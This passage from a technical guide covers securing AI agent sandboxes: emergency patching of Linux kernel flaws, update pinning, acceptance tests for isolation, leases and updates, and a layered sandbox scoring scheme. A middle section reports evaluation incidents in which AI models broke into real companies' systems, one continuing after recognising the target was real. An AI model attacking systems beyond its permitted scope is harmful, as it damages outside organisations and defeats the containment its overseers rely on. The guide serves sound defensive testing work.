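This arithmetic doesn't apply to malicious code that waits. If an attacker writes version 42 to behave normally for 30 days, the company will see nothing during a 76-hour rollout, whether it watches 5 hosts or 50. Engineers can set a test host's clock forward by a month, but that catches only code that relies on the local clock, not code that waits for a particular project. Comparing separate builds before the rollout is a better defence, as are the limits that the proxy and watchdog enforce afterwards.

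### Copy Fail and the cost of waiting

On 29 April 2026, researchers disclosed a Linux kernel flaw they named Copy Fail. It let an ordinary user become root on almost every version of Linux with a kernel released since 2017. According to UCLA (2026), the kernel's developers were told of the flaw on 23 March and committed a fix on 1 April, and a working public exploit appeared within 24 hours of the disclosure.

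Attackers were using the flaw early on, but accounts differ and nobody has established the scale of the attacks. Microsoft (2026) had seen limited activity, mostly people testing the public exploit, and expected more within days. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* describes active exploitation. GCVE records that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 1 May with a deadline of 15 May.

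Cloudflare, which runs servers in 330 cities, published a timeline of its response. It builds a new kernel about every week and reboots its servers on a four-week cycle. That routine didn't help here, because the month-old fix had not yet reached the kernel line that most of its servers used. Arges, Zaman and Islam, in *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability*, describe what happened next:

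- On the first evening, engineers tried to remove the vulnerable part of the kernel in a staging data centre. Other software turned out to depend on it, so they reversed the change before it reached production.
- Overnight, they drafted a small program that would block the vulnerable feature for all software except an approved list.
- The next afternoon, they measured which programs across the fleet used the feature and found one legitimate user.
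- That evening, a little over a day after the disclosure, they turned on the block through a separate control.
- On 4 May, the normal reboot process resumed with a repaired kernel.

Cloudflare also searched its logs from the 48 hours before the disclosure and reports no sign of an attack and no effect on customers. This is the company's own account, but it includes a failed first attempt. That failure supports testing even urgent changes. A temporary block gave Cloudflare time to install the permanent fix at its usual pace.

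The example company would have been less exposed than one that used containers. Microsoft warns that Copy Fail could let an attacker break out of a container, whereas a job in a microVM would gain root only in its own guest.

Januscape, a flaw in KVM that became public on 7 July 2026, would have worried the company more. According to UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*, nobody was known to have exploited it, though a public demonstration existed. The company relies on KVM to isolate each job, so it should have treated Januscape as an emergency without waiting for evidence of attacks.

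US government rules have moved towards judging flaws this way. A June directive from CISA (2026) to federal agencies bases priority on how exposed a machine is, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and what they gain. Its deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. In September, CISA gave agencies three days to fix three more exploited Linux kernel flaws, according to TechRadar's *Linux users beware*. The example company's ordinary schedule takes 76 hours, slightly longer than three days.

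### An emergency procedure

For a flaw in the host's kernel or KVM, the company could proceed as follows:

1. Two named people confirm from the developers' own notice that the flaw is real and affects the hosts.
2. The engineer on call tightens limits with her own key. She might block the vulnerable feature or stop new jobs from strangers' projects, after trying the change on one host.
3. The release team builds the fix on two separate machines and compares the results. Two holders of the targets keys sign it.
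4. The updaters install it on 1, 5, 22 and then 50 hosts, with waits of 30 minutes, one hour and one hour.
5. On each host, jobs get 15 minutes to finish. The supervisor then saves the remaining ones if the company has tested restoring them under the new kernel, and stops them if it hasn't.
6. Staff search the logs for attacks that happened before the fix and erase any host that looks suspicious. CISA also requires a check for earlier compromise in some cases.
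7. Once every host has a fixed image in both slots, the company raises the minimum permitted version.

The procedure shortens the waits but keeps every signature, version and expiry check. Those checks take seconds, so skipping them would save almost no time, and an attacker who could trigger a mode without them would no longer need a key. Getting two people to sign at three in the morning takes longer, so the company needs a rota of key holders. Staff who can't reach a signer will look for a way around the rule.

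Not counting installation time, the ordinary schedule leaves hosts exposed for 2,620 host-hours after the fix is ready. The emergency schedule reduces this to about 98. The company still watches the same number of hosts at each stage, so it has the same chance of catching a fault that appears immediately. It gives up the chance to catch faults that take more than an hour or two to develop, such as a slow memory leak. For a flaw with a public exploit, that is a good trade, because the company can return to an older fixed image or restart a leaking supervisor but can't recover stolen source code.

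### Automatic updates or a fixed version

Pinning means choosing an exact version and staying on it until somebody changes the setting. It protected some of LiteLLM's customers, and it leaves the company fewer combinations to approve for attestation. But pinning an old kernel didn't protect against Copy Fail, which affected nearly nine years of releases. Automatic updating has limits too, as Cloudflare's case shows, because it can't install a fix that nobody has yet prepared for the version in use.

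Automatic updates suit an individual developer or a small team with nobody assigned to read security notices. They should choose software whose updater runs separately from the agent, and check that the service is running again after each update. Agent Paaru's decision to update by hand is reasonable for someone who will remember to do it, but someone who forgets for six months is in effect not updating at all.

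Pinning suits an organisation that has test hosts, a named person who follows security notices and a practised way to install urgent fixes. The example company should pin the supervisor, the base image and every dependency, and automate the staged rollout of each new release once two people have signed it. It can give each pin a 30-day limit, after which someone has to replace it or give a reason for renewing it. An assessor who finds pinned versions should ask when each one last changed and how many hours the company's last urgent fix took to reach every host.

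## Testing the sandbox, supervisor and update process together

Every program described so far can work as designed while the system as a whole fails to confine a job. Suppose the example company's egress proxy identifies each job by its microVM's number and caches that job's list of allowed addresses for five minutes. The host supervisor reuses a number as soon as a job ends. Each program passes its own tests, but a new job that gets a recently used number also gets the previous job's list, so for up to five minutes it can reach addresses nobody approved for it. Testers would find this fault only by running two jobs in quick succession on a host with both programs.

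### Security tests that reached real companies

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests meant to be closed. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for AI developers, had set up the test environments.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, spread over six runs, that Anthropic found when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic had told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one and got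 into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

The prompt and the internet connection were each acceptable on their own. The prompt suited a closed test, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that realistic tests sometimes need an internet connection. Anthropic had also run the models without its usual misuse classifiers and monitoring because it assumed that the containment was working. It says that running models this way is safe only if the test is properly contained.

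Other customers of Irregular reported similar failures. OpenAI (2026) reported its own on 4 August, along with a separate problem in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Meta followed within days, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed its case on 18 September, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

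| Who disclosed it | What the models reached | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | Three organisations | The test machines had no internet access |
| OpenAI, 4 August (Irregular's test) | A real website with the fictional target's name | The machines had no internet access, and nobody owned the name |
| OpenAI, 4 August (AISI's test) | Outside accounts and services | Agents with deliberate internet access would know what they could use it for |
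| Meta, early August | Another company's service | The model had no internet access |
| Google, 18 September | Three companies, in May | The machines had no internet access, and nobody owned the name |

Google hadn't announced the incidents earlier because it saw no harm to the companies, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Irregular attributes the disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three scenarios. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents, and that outsiders can't verify anything in Irregular's account.

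According to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of one in 10,000, a company that watched 1,000 runs would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A short script that tried to open an outside connection from the same machine could have found the fault on its first attempt. The example company should therefore test each limit directly instead of waiting for an agent to find a gap.

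### An acceptance procedure

The company writes a test program and submits it as an ordinary job through the real control plane, with the same image and policy as the billing job. Microsoft warns that a separate test environment may differ from the production one in ways that affect security. The company can run harmless tests on a working host, but it needs a spare host built from the same images for tests that kill the supervisor or break an update.

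| Test | What the tester does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden reads and writes | Has the job try, as an ordinary user and as root, to read a marked file on the host and change the agent's configuration files | Every attempt fails, and the files' hashes stay the same |
| Unapproved destinations | Has the job try the company's own outside server by name and by number, the metadata address and a neighbouring job | None of them receives anything, including a name lookup, and a log outside the job shows the refusals |
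| Secrets | Searches the job's memory, disk and environment for every real key | The search finds none, and the placeholder still works through the proxy |
| Resource limits | Has the job request 5 GB of memory, 300 processes and too much disk space | The job stays within its limits, its guest supervisor still responds, and the other nine jobs slow down by less than 10% |
| Supervisor failure | Kills the supervisor and prevents a restart while the job sends data every second | The last data arrives within 30 seconds, and the watchdog deletes the microVM 240 seconds after the last confirmed heartbeat |
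| Logs | Has the job run a marked command and attempt a forbidden connection, then destroys the microVM one second later | Both events are in the outside log, unaltered |
| Bad updates | Offers the updater an unsigned file, an expired one and an older one | The updater refuses and reports each one, and the installed version doesn't change |
| Failed update | Installs one version that crashes at start-up and another that runs but fails its health check | The host returns to the previous version with all limits in force, and can download the next update |

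The test program runs inside the job, so the tester should judge the results from records kept outside the job. The tester should also pair each forbidden action with a permitted one. For example, the job should try to reach an outside server and download a package from the company's mirror at the same time. If both fail, the whole network may be down, and the test hasn't shown that the proxy's rules work. The tester should then remove one limit and confirm that the test fails. The tester should also plant a marked key in the job and check that the search for secrets finds it, because a search that misses the planted key would miss a real one too.

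The supervisor test needs several repetitions because the result depends on when in the 10-second heartbeat cycle the supervisor dies. If someone has set the lease to 35 seconds by mistake, the job keeps its network access for 25 to 35 seconds after the supervisor fails, and a single test has a 50% chance of passing. Ten tests at random moments would all pass about once in 1,000 tries. The tester should also freeze the supervisor without killing it, since a frozen program leaves its connections open and the proxy might treat it as alive.

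The update test can also mislead if it uses an old release from the company's archive. Such a release usually has a lower version number and has also expired, so a host that refuses it may be checking only one of those things. The tester needs an unexpired file with a lower version number and an expired file with a higher one. Signing these with the company's real keys would put approved but misleading files into circulation, so the tester should sign them with separate test keys that the spare host is set up to trust.

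After these tests, the company should repeat the file, network and secret tests in the situations where two programs meet:

- on a job that keeps running while version 42 of the supervisor takes over from version 41, and again after a return to version 41
- on a job that the supervisor has restored from a snapshot
- on the second of two jobs that start in quick succession with different lists of allowed addresses, which would expose the fault in the opening example

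A script tests only what its author thought of, so the company should also test with a real agent. In SC Media, Karliner recommends checking what happens when an agent's task is blocked, a tool fails or hostile text redirects it. Anthropic's incidents support this advice, since in two of the three, the model looked elsewhere after it couldn't reach its intended target. The company could ask an agent to install a library that the company's package mirror doesn't have and, in a separate test, tell an agent to break out of the sandbox. Each test passes only if the agent doesn't reach anything its policy doesn't allow and its refused attempts raise an alert.

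The agent's own restraint shouldn't count towards a pass. In Anthropic's incidents, one model recognised that its target was real and continued. Another suspected it was on the real internet but then decided it wasn't. The newest stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, but an operator who needs a firm limit can't rely on behaviour that varies this much.

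Passing the whole procedure shows that the tested configuration had none of the known failures. It doesn't prove containment, because a job might exploit a kernel flaw that nobody has found, and a tester can't try every sequence of events. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* states that none of the company's attacking agents has escaped its sandbox. The strength of such a claim depends on the number and variety of attempts, but agents built on the same model tend to try the same things.

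### Scoring a sandbox by layer

georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* proposes a way for companies buying a sandbox to compare products before they can test them. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and rates each for strength, from 0 to 4, and granularity, from 0 to 3. A list of tags shows which systems the product runs on. The first version is still open to review by other engineers.

The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines strength by how a job could get around the control:

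- **0:** nothing enforces the limit.
- **1:** the job can ignore it, as with proxy settings in environment variables.
- **2:** a separate program enforces it, and the operator can reconfigure that program.
- **3:** the kernel enforces it, and nobody can weaken it during the session.
- **4:** the thing to protect doesn't exist inside the sandbox, or the processor's virtualisation separates the job from it.

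Granularity runs from no control (0) through an on-off switch (1) and lists of permitted items (2) to rules that inspect each request (3). By the guide's tables, the example company's billing job would score roughly as follows:

| Layer | What the billing job has | Strength | Granularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | A Firecracker microVM | 4 | 1 |
| Resource limits | Memory and processors fixed when the microVM starts | 4 | 2 |
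| Files | A separate disk that holds only the project copy | 4 | 1 |
| Network | A decrypting proxy as the only way out | 2 | 3 |
| Credentials | Real keys held only by the proxy | 4 | 3 |
| Control of actions | No separate policy on what the job does with its access | 0 | 0 |
| Records | A log of every command and connection | 2 | 2 |

The strengths add up to 20 out of 28. Suppose a faulty policy file opens the network completely. The network score falls to 0 and the total to 18, still 90% of the original, but any script in the new library can now send the billing program's source code to a stranger. A container with a strength of 2 on every layer totals only 14, but it addresses data theft under the taxonomy's rule, which requires at least 2 for files, network and credentials. The microVM with the open network addresses that threat only in part.

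An assessor should therefore read the seven scores separately and identify the risk behind each low one. georgebuilds says the most common set-up is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, and calls it "a false sense of security".

High scores are also uncertain. A virtual machine gets a 4 for isolation, but the agent that Trail of Bits tested escaped from one. When products are combined, the taxonomy takes the higher score at each layer, which assumes that the products don't interfere with each other. If a company installs a monitoring tool inside a microVM where the agent has root, the tool's published score may no longer apply. The guide covers part of this problem by stating that a control inside the sandbox can't be stronger than the isolation around it.

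TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* praises the taxonomy, which it dates to March 2026, but points out that nearly all of the product scores were inferred from documentation. It also finds two omissions: no layer covers what happens after containment fails, such as shutting down the agent or replacing its credentials, and the score for records ignores how quickly a warning reaches a person. The author is the chief executive of Coder, a company in this market, so he has a commercial interest in how buyers judge these products, but both omissions are fair criticisms. The seven layers also leave out the update channel, so a product could score well even if one stolen key were enough to replace its supervisor.

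The project supplies a program called ast-probe that runs inside a sandbox and scores the sandbox by testing it directly. It would have detected the open network in the example. But it can't detect logs or monitors outside the sandbox, it gives no credential score if it finds no secrets to test, and it misclassifies some virtual machines as unprotected processes. The company could use the probe as a quick check but would still need its own tests of leases, logs and updates.

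### When to test again

A result applies to the configuration that produced it. SC Media recommends repeating the relevant tests whenever models, tools, integrations or permissions change significantly. The company could decide what to repeat like this:

| Change | What could go wrong | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It finds a route that the old model missed | Tests with a real agent |
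| New tool | The tool runs outside the sandbox or brings a key with it | Files, destinations and secrets, and tests with a real agent |
| New allowed host | The host accepts uploads or passes requests to other sites | Destinations, covering each function the host offers |
| New policy or feature flag | The change removes a limit by accident | Files, destinations, secrets and resource limits |
| New supervisor version | Start-up order, leases, logs or rollback stop working | Everything, before the staged rollout begins |

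A new base image or host kernel also calls for the full procedure, because every other limit depends on it.

Some changes happen without the company doing anything. Someone may register a domain that matches a name in a test, or a provider may add a host to its own allowlist. For this reason, Irregular now recommends rechecking test environments before each run. The Record reports Woodward's objection that this would have helped only if the real domain had appeared after Irregular designed the test, and Irregular doesn't say that it did. Repeating a check also can't help if it never covered the fault. The example company can run the harmless tests on every host each night, including a direct attempt to reach its outside server, and stop sending jobs to any host that fails.

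The company should store each test result with the hashes of the supervisor, kernel, firmware, image and policy tested. The control plane can then refuse to send jobs to a host whose combination has no passing result. This takes more work than attestation, which can approve each component separately. With the supervisor, kernel and firmware versions assumed earlier, the company has to test 12 combinations. If the full procedure takes two hours, each new policy requires 24 hours of testing, which is a good reason to retire old versions quickly.
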